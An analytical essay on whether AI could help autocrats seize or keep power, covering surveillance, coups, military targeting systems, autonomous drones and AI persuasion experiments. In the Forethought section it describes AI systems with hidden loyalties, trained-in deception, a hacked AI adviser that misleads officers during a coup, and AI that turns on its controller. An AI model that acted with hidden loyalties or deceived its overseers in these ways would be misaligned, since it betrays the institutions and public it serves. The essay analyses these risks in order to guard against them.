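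A dictator might welcome some of this, since people who distrust each other find it hard to organise. But distrust also makes them poorer, and a ruler who wants tax revenue or a strong army shares in that loss. East Germans had an obvious reason to distrust each other, because the informers were ordinary people who reported on their own friends, neighbours and colleagues.

Unlike the Stasi, an AI system doesn't need people to inform on their friends. If Xu is right that people find digital surveillance less intrusive, such a system might deter opposition as well as the Stasi did while doing less damage to trust and the economy. That would be an advantage for autocracies that the token calculation leaves out. But people might also stop confiding in each other once they knew that any phone in the room could be recording them. Nobody yet has the decades of data needed to find out.

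### What frightened people hide

Xu thinks digital surveillance solves the autocrat's information problem, which is that people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them. Other political scientists think surveillance can make the problem worse. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts have argued that frightened people hide their views, so a ruler's AI learns from misleading data. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace have made a similar argument.

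Suppose 30 per cent of a population opposes the government and nine out of ten opponents hide it. A system that classified every message correctly would identify 3 per cent of people as critical. Then a failed harvest doubles opposition to 60 per cent, and the police respond with a wave of arrests, after which 19 out of 20 opponents hide their views. The system would still identify 3 per cent as critical. The ruler would conclude that nothing had changed, although a majority of the country now opposed him.

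The software may also learn from bad examples, because a model trained on police files learns to recognise the kinds of people the police already arrest. Suppose officers have always suspected students and ignored truck drivers. The model will flag more students, the officers will arrest them, and those arrests will become examples for the next model. A more powerful model trained on the same files would copy the officers' habits more exactly but still overlook the truck drivers.

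More capable AI could get around some of this. People watch what they say about politics, but they are less careful about what they buy, whom they meet and how late they stay. A model that combined years of such details might detect that a man who praises the president in public spends every Thursday evening with three people who lost their jobs for criticising him. This would work best against organisers, because recruiting members, passing on money and agreeing on a time and place all leave traces. So Xu is probably right about radicals, and better AI should make them easier to find.

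AI surveillance would help much less with the silent majority. Most people who dislike a government do nothing about it, so there is little for a model to detect. Whether they would join a protest depends on how many others they saw in the street, and many of them don't know themselves whether they would. A ruler needs to know this to judge how safe he is, and he needs to know which policies are making people angry. Better AI could make matters worse if he trusted its reports and stopped looking for other signs of trouble.

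Surveillance can still help an autocrat who badly misjudges the public mood, because he can stay in power as long as he can arrest anyone who tries to organise opposition. His ignorance would mainly harm the people he rules, because he would keep bad policies for longer. It would endanger him only if a crisis made so many people protest at once that arresting the organisers no longer helped.

Autocracies can learn more by letting people complain about some things. According to research that Frantz and colleagues cite, China's censors often leave posts about local corruption online because the national leadership uses them to monitor local officials. A language model could read all of these posts and give the leadership a detailed account of which mayors take bribes. The leadership would learn much less about what the same people think of it, because they know it is risky to write that down.

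## Whether rulers would still need other people to carry out orders

Even a government that knows exactly who its opponents are needs people to arrest and guard them and to break up protests. Soldiers and police have usually obeyed such orders, but they have sometimes refused, and a few governments have fallen partly as a result.

### When soldiers would not fire

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for gunshot wounds. Some of the militiamen failed to report for duty. The acting party chief of the district asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and told his forces to hold back unless the marchers attacked them. No order to shoot came. The crowd was much larger than officials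 had expected, and they couldn't be sure their own men would obey.

Refusal was more direct in Moscow in August 1991, when a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, stayed in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, surveyed the building and refused to storm it. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The coup collapsed within three days.

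One person's refusal often doesn't stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed and later imprisoned him, and his soldiers entered the city under other officers. The army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. In Bahrain in 2011, the protesters were mostly Shia, and the Sunni monarchy had filled its security forces with Sunnis, many of them recruited abroad. Those forces cleared the protest camp.

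Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides. Soldiers and police were more likely to do so when the crowd was large and varied enough to include people they knew. Part of the link between defections and success probably exists because soldiers also desert governments that are already losing.

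Governments can make defection less likely by choosing whom they recruit. The political scientist Eva Bellin compared the Arab uprisings of 2011 and found that armies with their own professional identity, as in Tunisia and Egypt, tended to stand aside. Where family, sect or patronage tied the officers to the ruler, as in Syria, the army fought for him. But a ruler who promotes his relatives passes over better officers, and he has a limited number of relatives to choose from. With obedient machines, he would not have to give up competence to get loyalty, and he could buy as many as he could afford.

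### What officers expect of each other

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers who hear that a coup has begun mainly want to avoid a battle inside the army and avoid ending up on the losing side. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do. Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed many participants in Ghana's. He found that successful plotters act as though they have already won. They seize the radio station early because a broadcast reaches every barracks at the same moment, and every officer knows that the others have heard it.

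A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose that joining a successful coup brings an officer a gain G, joining a failed one costs him a loss L, and staying out brings neither. If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, he should join when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

If an officer considers prison four times as bad as a promotion is good, he joins the coup only when he thinks it has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. In this model, his opinion of the plotters doesn't affect his decision. A convincing broadcast can raise thousands of officers' estimates of that chance within a minute, and a rival broadcast can lower them as quickly.

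In Singh's data, the most senior officers succeeded in about two-thirds of their coup attempts, and the lowest ranks in less than a third. Generals can call meetings and send orders down the chain of command, which makes their victory look certain. The Moscow plotters had these advantages but failed after they let the evening news show Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank.

If Singh is right, rulers have feared doubt among their soldiers at least as much as conscience. AI could remove both obstacles. If a plotter had a few thousand reliable machines, he and everyone else would know in advance that part of his force would act. Officers who had never liked him might then join him because they expected him to win. A coup might therefore need far fewer machines than defeating the army would.

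### Three ways around human soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how this could happen. It describes three ways AI could make a coup easier.

One possibility is that AI will be loyal only to the person who holds an office. In Forethought's example, a country facing a hostile rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict. This could happen without anyone planning a coup at the time. Something similar could happen in civilian agencies. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI workers would let a leader use all of these powers selectively against his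 opponents.

An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army or a ministry while working for somebody else. That could be a foreign government, but Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. A single compromised system could run in thousands of places, so whoever controlled it would not have to recruit spies one at a time. In April 2025 Forethought judged that the deception people could train into AI systems was basic and easy to discover. It feared that this would change, especially if one company's AI became much stronger than anything its auditors had.

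The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might have AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They could use it to take over the army's robots or secretly build their own, even if the army had bought no disloyal machines. Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best models, because rising costs will reduce the number of leading developers and AI will replace the researchers there who now use those models every day.

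One of its scenarios fits Singh's theory closely. In it, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. The hacked adviser serves the same purpose as a captured radio station, but each officer gets the message in private from a source he trusts.

Forethought also points out that a coup leader could later replace his human allies with AI. A general who foresaw this would have good reason to refuse at the start, because the ruler would no longer need him once he had helped build an obedient army. But generals may not think that far ahead. Many past plotters have trusted leaders who later purged them.

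The argument depends on AI well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote. The systems would surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and companies could perhaps run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Overt and hidden loyalties matter only if governments and armies have put AI into important roles. The argument does not require a single dominant AI company or a particular kind of government. It also does not require AI that its makers truly control, because a plotter could succeed with an AI that later turned on him.

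Forethought's evidence is mainly reasoning, scenarios and the history of ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. It shows that the routes are possible, but not how likely they are.

### Slow armies, disobedient AI and rivals

Armies are cautious about automating, and none is about to let robots guard its capital. Forethought accepts that they will be careful but expects competition and war to speed up adoption. It adds that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter wouldn't need a fully automated army. This is a good reply, but it matters which part of the army is automated, since submarine-hunting drones would be of little use for holding a television station.

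AI systems might also refuse orders. If developers trained military systems to reject unlawful orders, every copy might refuse at once, which no human army has ever done. Forethought wants developers to train them this way, but notes that current military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of law to the human operator. In a constitutional crisis, both sides would claim to be acting lawfully, and a president could use AI to write a persuasive legal case for his orders. Human soldiers face the same confusion, but they can call their families, look at the crowd and ask each other what is going on, while a machine has only the information that its operators and sensors provide.

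In a human army, some soldiers will obey a bad order, while others delay or sabotage it. Identical machines are more likely to all respond the same way, so an AI army might block a coup completely or not resist at all, depending on its training. Rules that forbid AI to help anyone seize power could therefore be extremely valuable, but the person with authority over the system may be the one most tempted to remove those rules.

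The third objection is that a plotter's rivals would have AI too. Forethought largely agrees, saying that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. It therefore wants those capabilities shared among several institutions. The objection applies best to a company chief who hopes to beat the state at hacking, and much less to a president who already has robots stationed outside parliament.

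### Lavender

Evidence from Gaza concerns a less dramatic change, in which people stay in the chain of command but check very little. Most of what the public knows about Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call for an investigation published in April 2024.

According to these officers, the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and so decided how long the list would be. At one point it held about 37,000 names. People also approved each strike, chose the bomb and set the number of civilians they were willing to kill. The officers said that early in the war this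 number was 15 or 20 for a junior militant.

If an analyst spent the reported 20 seconds on each name, approving the whole list would take:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

One person working eight hours a day could finish in 26 days. At 20 minutes a name, which is still short for a decision to kill someone, the same work would take about six years.

The officers' error rate of about 10 per cent came from a manual check of several hundred names. If the same rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people on it would have had a loose connection to a militant group or none. The rate counts only misidentified targets, not families who died with a correctly identified militant or strikes on houses that the target had already left.

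The Israeli military denies the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. In both accounts, a human analyst approves each target. The accounts differ on whether the analyst really examined the evidence, and outsiders can't settle that without the military's records. The officers' stories are hard to dismiss because they are detailed and similar, but all six officers were anonymous and may have known only their own part of the system.

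In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, publicly refused to take part in operations against Palestinians in the occupied territories. In the Lavender investigation, by contrast, one officer described himself as little more than a stamp of approval, and another said the machine's coldness made the work easier. This suggests that software can make people less likely to refuse orders even when it doesn't replace them. But people still worked with Lavender, and the public learned about it because some of them talked.

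### A map of people to deport

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses a tool called ELITE from the data company Palantir. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites internal ICE documents, obtained by the news site 404 Media, which describe software that shows possible deportation targets on a map. It produces a file on each person and a score for how likely they are to live at a given address. The data come from government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet.

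ELITE therefore helps officers decide where to look, but they still choose the place, knock on the door and make the arrest. In sworn testimony from a case in Oregon, quoted in *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), an ICE official compared the tool to Google Maps. He said officers wouldn't go to a house with a single pin and a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there, but would go somewhere denser.

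That preference changes what a weak score can do. Suppose an apartment block has 20 pins, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being right. The chance of finding at least one of the people is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent

A raid there would probably find somebody on the list. But on average 18 of the 20 pins would be wrong, and officers would also meet many residents whom the software had never marked. Officers can therefore end up raiding a whole building based on software that is too inaccurate to justify a visit to one house.

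The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, describes ELITE very differently, as a tool that produces standardised address data and should not be the main basis for decisions with legal consequences. It therefore does not classify ELITE as "high impact" AI, which would require stricter safeguards. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point to officers' testimony that they also used it to find "target rich" areas. The department's description may be accurate about the reason written on an arrest form, but it doesn't fit well with officers using the map to choose a neighbourhood.

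Neither ELITE's error rate nor the time officers spend checking a lead is public. The public knows more on these points about Lavender, a secret military system. According to the description of Loftus's *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (2026), the government never published a privacy assessment that the law requires. According to the headline, the new hires had access before they passed background checks.

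ICE is also buying more of this technology. TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reported in April 2025 that Palantir had won a contract worth almost $30 million for a system whose functions include "targeting and enforcement prioritization". It is unclear how ELITE relates to that contract. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the agency wanted to add records from LexisNexis, a large data broker, to a Palantir system.

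None of this has reduced the number of ICE officers. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents, more than doubling its force. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after they bought face recognition, so software can save labour in some police work. At ICE it seems to have given a growing workforce more places to go. Those officers can still resign, leak documents or testify, and the Oregon testimony exists because an official had to answer questions in court.

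### Drones without operators

Weapons have come closer than databases to removing people from the decision entirely. In Ukraine this is mainly because radio jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, and AI guidance lets the drone finish its attack after the link fails. According to the website Trench Art, this guidance spread widely among small Ukrainian attack drones in 2025 and reached larger fixed-wing models in 2026. In most of these attacks, a person picks the target and the software steers the final stretch.

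On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, says the drone had no antenna. It carried a small commercial Nvidia computer, and its operators had probably programmed it to look for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the operators had sent it towards a particular place. Kramer, who covered the attack for the New York Times, writes that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station.

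People therefore chose the area and the kind of object to attack, and the software was supposed to find the object and strike it. Nobody could contact the drone once it was in the air, so nobody could review its choice of target before it struck. Nobody has published an error rate for such drones, and a single attack isn't enough to calculate one.

The strike was the first recorded case of Russia using a fully autonomous AI attack drone, according to a New York Times analysis that the Dominican Republic Post cites. It may not have been the first autonomous killing of the war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Another Russian model, the V2U, also appears to operate autonomously. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign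 Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and that V2Us have selected targets independently and flown in coordinated groups.

Fully autonomous weapons are still the exception. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that they do not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thinks hundreds or thousands could be operating within a few years. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, according to figures from President Zelensky that The Moscow Times (2026) reported, but these machines are remote-controlled or semi-autonomous. They keep soldiers away from the most dangerous places but still need operators, who can refuse orders.

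Command posts may be changing more than the drones. Both armies are building software that combines reports from the front and gives commanders options. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that both sides say a human makes the final choice, but that outsiders can't check this. She added that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests. This resembles the officers' account of Lavender, except that a commander makes the decision instead of an analyst. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

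On 21 November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed the mandate (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Even a binding agreement might do little to restrain a dictator at home, because the convention applies to armed conflict and not to riots or other internal disturbances.

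### How far machines have replaced people

No known government could police a city without human officers, so a fully automated coup is still a forecast. By late 2026 machines had taken over much of the work of finding people and, in a few weapons, the final decision to strike, but very little of the work of controlling a population. A drone that can kill a protester still can't search an apartment, guard a prison or question a suspect. Even the drone in Zaporizhzhia needed people to build, program and launch it, and Xinjiang's police platform depends on officers to detain the people on its lists.

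A ruler gains a good deal before he reaches that point, however. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all obey is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If software reduces the number needed to three, the chance rises to 86 per cent. Singh's work suggests that the choices wouldn't be independent, because people watch each other. But a smaller group is also easier to select, reward and keep away from doubters.

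The people who remain may be further from the victims. The militiamen in Leipzig lived among the marchers, while a technician who programs a drone to recognise propane tanks may never see who is standing next to one. But each of these people can stop much more than a single soldier could. An engineer who refuses to maintain a targeting system may disable the whole system, and a company can refuse too, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over the limits on military use of its models. Refusal is therefore still possible, but more of it depends on a small number of technicians, commanders and suppliers, whom a ruler can watch and replace more easily than an army.

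## Whether AI can manipulate whole populations

A ruler would need fewer soldiers and technicians if most people supported him or believed that resistance was hopeless. AI might help him by changing people's opinions, persuading his opponents to stay at home, producing so much text and video that other views are hard to find, or deceiving a few officials at a critical moment. Each of these needs different evidence. Experiments that measure average opinion can show whether AI wins people over, but they are little help in assessing the risk of a coup, which might succeed because one general believed a forged order.

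### How far one conversation moves people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, using 76,977 responses from British adults. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their view, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people about 9 points towards the model's side, compared with 6 points for reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

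Some of the same researchers then tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI as slow and brief as the debaters, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

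In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments before real elections, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of video adverts in the two previous presidential elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said about one in ten respondents there switched their vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

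Everyone in these election experiments talked to a chatbot that supported one candidate or the other, so the gap in vote choice between the groups combines persuasion in both directions. Canadians who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who talked to his rival's chatbot, but they had moved 5 points from their own earlier answers.

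Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the American effect lasted more than a month. They based this on whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still far from their starting point at the follow-up. A direct comparison of the two groups suggested that about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference lasted, but it was too imprecise to rule out no lasting effect.

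### Facts, falsehoods and personal data

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 British study, models told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it had to avoid them. Persuading people with true information isn't manipulation, so only part of the effect these experiments measured was manipulation.

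But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most effective model, instructions, training and use of personal data. This would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. Such a conversation would contain 22.5 checkable claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The number of false claims per conversation would be roughly:

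Most persuasive combination: 22.5 × 0.30 = 6.8

Average conversation: 5.6 × 0.16 = 0.9

Lying didn't seem to help in itself, since a model told to make things up made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models' false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 2026 contest with debaters found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people could barely tell when their partner was getting things wrong. A ruler with a weak case could therefore fill it with false claims without making it much less persuasive, especially where people can't check independent sources.

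Many people fear that AI will use personal data to find each person's weak spot. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this in online debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4 per cent of the pairs where one did better than the other. Gizmodo's *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are* reported this as "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different claim. The study measured the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate, and these were 81 per cent higher with GPT-4 than with a human, with a margin of error from 26 to 161 per cent. Without the personal data, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans.

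Later studies found much smaller benefits from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study tried several methods, including training models on people's demographics, politics and explanations of their own views, but personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Basic personal data therefore probably adds little. But years of private messages would reveal much more about someone than their age, party and opinion on one issue, and none of these experiments gave a model data that detailed.

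### Getting people to act, or to stay at home

Changing someone's mind is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A ruler might therefore find AI more useful for getting supporters to a rally than for converting opponents, although attending one takes much more effort than signing a petition.

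Chatbots have had less success in persuading opponents not to vote. In the American election experiment, they told the other side's supporters, for instance, that one vote makes no difference or that abstaining is a form of protest. These people's stated likelihood of voting rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. When the chatbots encouraged their own side's supporters to vote, the likelihood rose by about 2.5 points.

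A protester in a dictatorship faces a different decision, because he may be afraid or expect few others to turn up. *Propaganda as Signaling* (Huang, 2015) surveyed students at a Chinese university and found that those with more exposure to state propaganda were no more satisfied with the political system, but thought the government was stronger and were less willing to join in dissent. A survey can't prove that the propaganda caused this, but it suggests that propaganda can discourage people from protesting without making them any happier with the system. Opinion experiments might therefore miss its main benefit to a ruler. AI could do something similar by inventing thousands of local people who say they won't be at a planned march, though it's unknown whether this would work.

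### What the experiments leave out

The researchers paid people to take part, and a campaign can't pay everyone to spend ten minutes with a chatbot. The effect on a whole population depends on how many people have the conversation:

Average shift = share of people reached × shift among those reached

If 10 per cent of voters talked to the AI and moved 12.9 points, average opinion would move by 1.3 points that day and by about 0.2 points several months later. A referee's report on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) adds that people who agree to talk to a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that many other messages compete for attention in a national election.

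Nobody argued the other side in most of these conversations, so the experiments are a poor model of an American election but a better one of a country whose government silences its critics. However, the chatbots did not belong to a government that people had reason to distrust.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena and colleagues, offers some historical evidence about state control of the media by comparing German areas with better and worse radio reception. Before 1933, when political news on the radio was slanted against the Nazis, radio reduced their vote. That effect reversed within five weeks of the Nazis taking control of the stations. Later broadcasts helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews, but mainly where antisemitism was already strong, and the propaganda backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

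Censorship can also last because people stop looking for uncensored information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for getting around China's internet controls. Nearly half never used them, and very few of the others read blocked foreign news. Students' habits and beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to read it for several months. A government's AI may therefore face little competition, even when people could find other information.

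### Adverts and floods of text

Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that $187 million had been spent promoting AI-generated adverts in the US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That figure is the cost of showing the adverts, including any that used AI only for a background image. Researchers have not yet established how many votes the adverts changed.

The best guide is an earlier field experiment, in which Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned two million American voters to see or not see an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of online adverts against Donald Trump in 2020. The adverts had no detectable effect on overall turnout, but they raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that survey experiments may overstate the effect of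 adverts, partly because participants pay more attention than ordinary viewers do. AI might produce more effective adverts than people did in 2020, but they would have to be much more effective to decide anything except a close election.

Governments have also used AI for covert propaganda. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes research on a website that published far more articles on more topics after it adopted AI. Readers found the new articles as credible and persuasive as the old ones. AI had made the propaganda easier to produce, but that doesn't mean more people believed it. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. It found no sign that the models had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences.

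A flood of text can help a government without persuading anyone, if it distracts people or makes other views hard to find. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to praise the country or change the subject. If each post took 50 tokens, at an assumed $5 per million tokens, AI could write all of them for:

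448 million × 50 × $5 ÷ 1 million = $112,000

The government would still need accounts that looked real. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes AI-made content as prevalent on most social media sites, but leaves its significance to future research. To measure the effect of a flood of such content, researchers would have to find out what people would otherwise have read or discussed, which an opinion survey might miss completely.

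### Deceiving a few people

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. Later that year Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, took a video call from someone impersonating a former Ukrainian foreign minister. The caller's questions made Cardin suspicious, and he ended the call.

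These cases show that AI can fool people in responsible jobs, but not how often it succeeds, because most failed attempts never become public. Even a low success rate could be enough if plotters sent a fake order to many officers, though one suspicious officer might warn the rest.

Armies can protect themselves against faked orders by using code words, calling back on a known number and requiring two people to confirm an order. Officers would also usually discover the deception within hours or days, so faked orders are much more useful for seizing power, when a few hours may be decisive, than for governing a country afterwards.

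### Why persuasion may have a low ceiling

Political scientists have long found that campaigns change few minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to change this less than people fear. They think most people will still follow little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

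Many AI researchers are more worried. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet*, itself sceptical, cites a survey in which 79 per cent of AI researchers were seriously concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. They know more than political scientists about how the models may develop, but less about how voters behave.

Larger models may not be much more persuasive. The 2025 British study estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points to a model's effect. But two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. Special training also made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older of those versions. Better training could therefore make models more persuasive, and a ruler's opponents could use some of the same methods.

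The sceptics are probably right about adverts and single conversations. They have less evidence about AI systems that people consult every day. Nyhan and colleagues themselves make an exception for states that control how AI is developed. Such states could build their preferred account of events into the models.

### An assistant that stays for years

No experiment has come close to testing Amodei's fear of models that spend years learning about the people they influence.

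Short experiments show that biased advice can sway people who aren't expecting persuasion. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in 2022, Americans read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia and then questioned a simulated voice assistant. A single biased answer shifted voting preferences by more than 40 per cent on the study's measure. But the participants knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no stake in the result, so their opinions were unusually easy to change. Yujin Potter and colleagues tested a more familiar choice in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), in which 935 American voters discussed Biden and Trump with language models. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

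Nobody knows whether such effects would add up. Suppose that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, and that each leaves behind the 1.9 points that remained in the 2026 follow-up. If these remnants simply accumulated, a year would move the person by:

12 × 1.9 = 23 points

That would be enough to turn many opponents into supporters. But the twelfth conversation might add almost nothing because it repeats what the person has already heard, or the person might tire of the subject and stop listening. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up matters far more than a few points in a single conversation.

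An assistant could also influence its user without arguing, for example by leaving a protest out of a news summary or describing a new law only in the government's terms. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so hundreds of millions of people may already use assistants with political limits, though the limits' long-term effect on opinion is unknown. Outsiders may be able to influence assistants too. A researcher told SEE Check that a claim will "become a fact" for these systems if their data repeats it often enough.

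Users may notice crude bias. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and people publicised it within hours. A slight slant in thousands of ordinary answers would be much harder to detect, especially if every assistant in the country had the same slant. People who did detect it might keep using the assistant for recipes and tax forms but trust it on politics no more than state television.

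## Whether power makes leaders worse

An autocrat who needs few soldiers, officials or believers can do more or less what he wants, so the danger he poses depends heavily on his aims. Rulers with that much freedom have often behaved terribly. There are at least four possible explanations, and they have very different implications for how a ruler whom nobody can remove would behave.

### Corruption, selection, impunity and fear

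Suppose a mayor takes no bribes in his first year and one a week by his tenth. Power may have corrupted him, with years of people laughing at his jokes and praising his plans leading him to believe that the city owes him something. If power changes people this way, a ruler whom nobody can remove would keep getting worse, and starting with a kind person would only delay the harm.

The mayor may instead have been crooked all along, and may have won the election because he was willing to lie about honest rivals. This selection effect can be large even if nobody changes. If one person in 20 is ruthless, and ruthless people are ten times as likely as others to win power, the share of rulers who are ruthless is:

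(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 34 per cent

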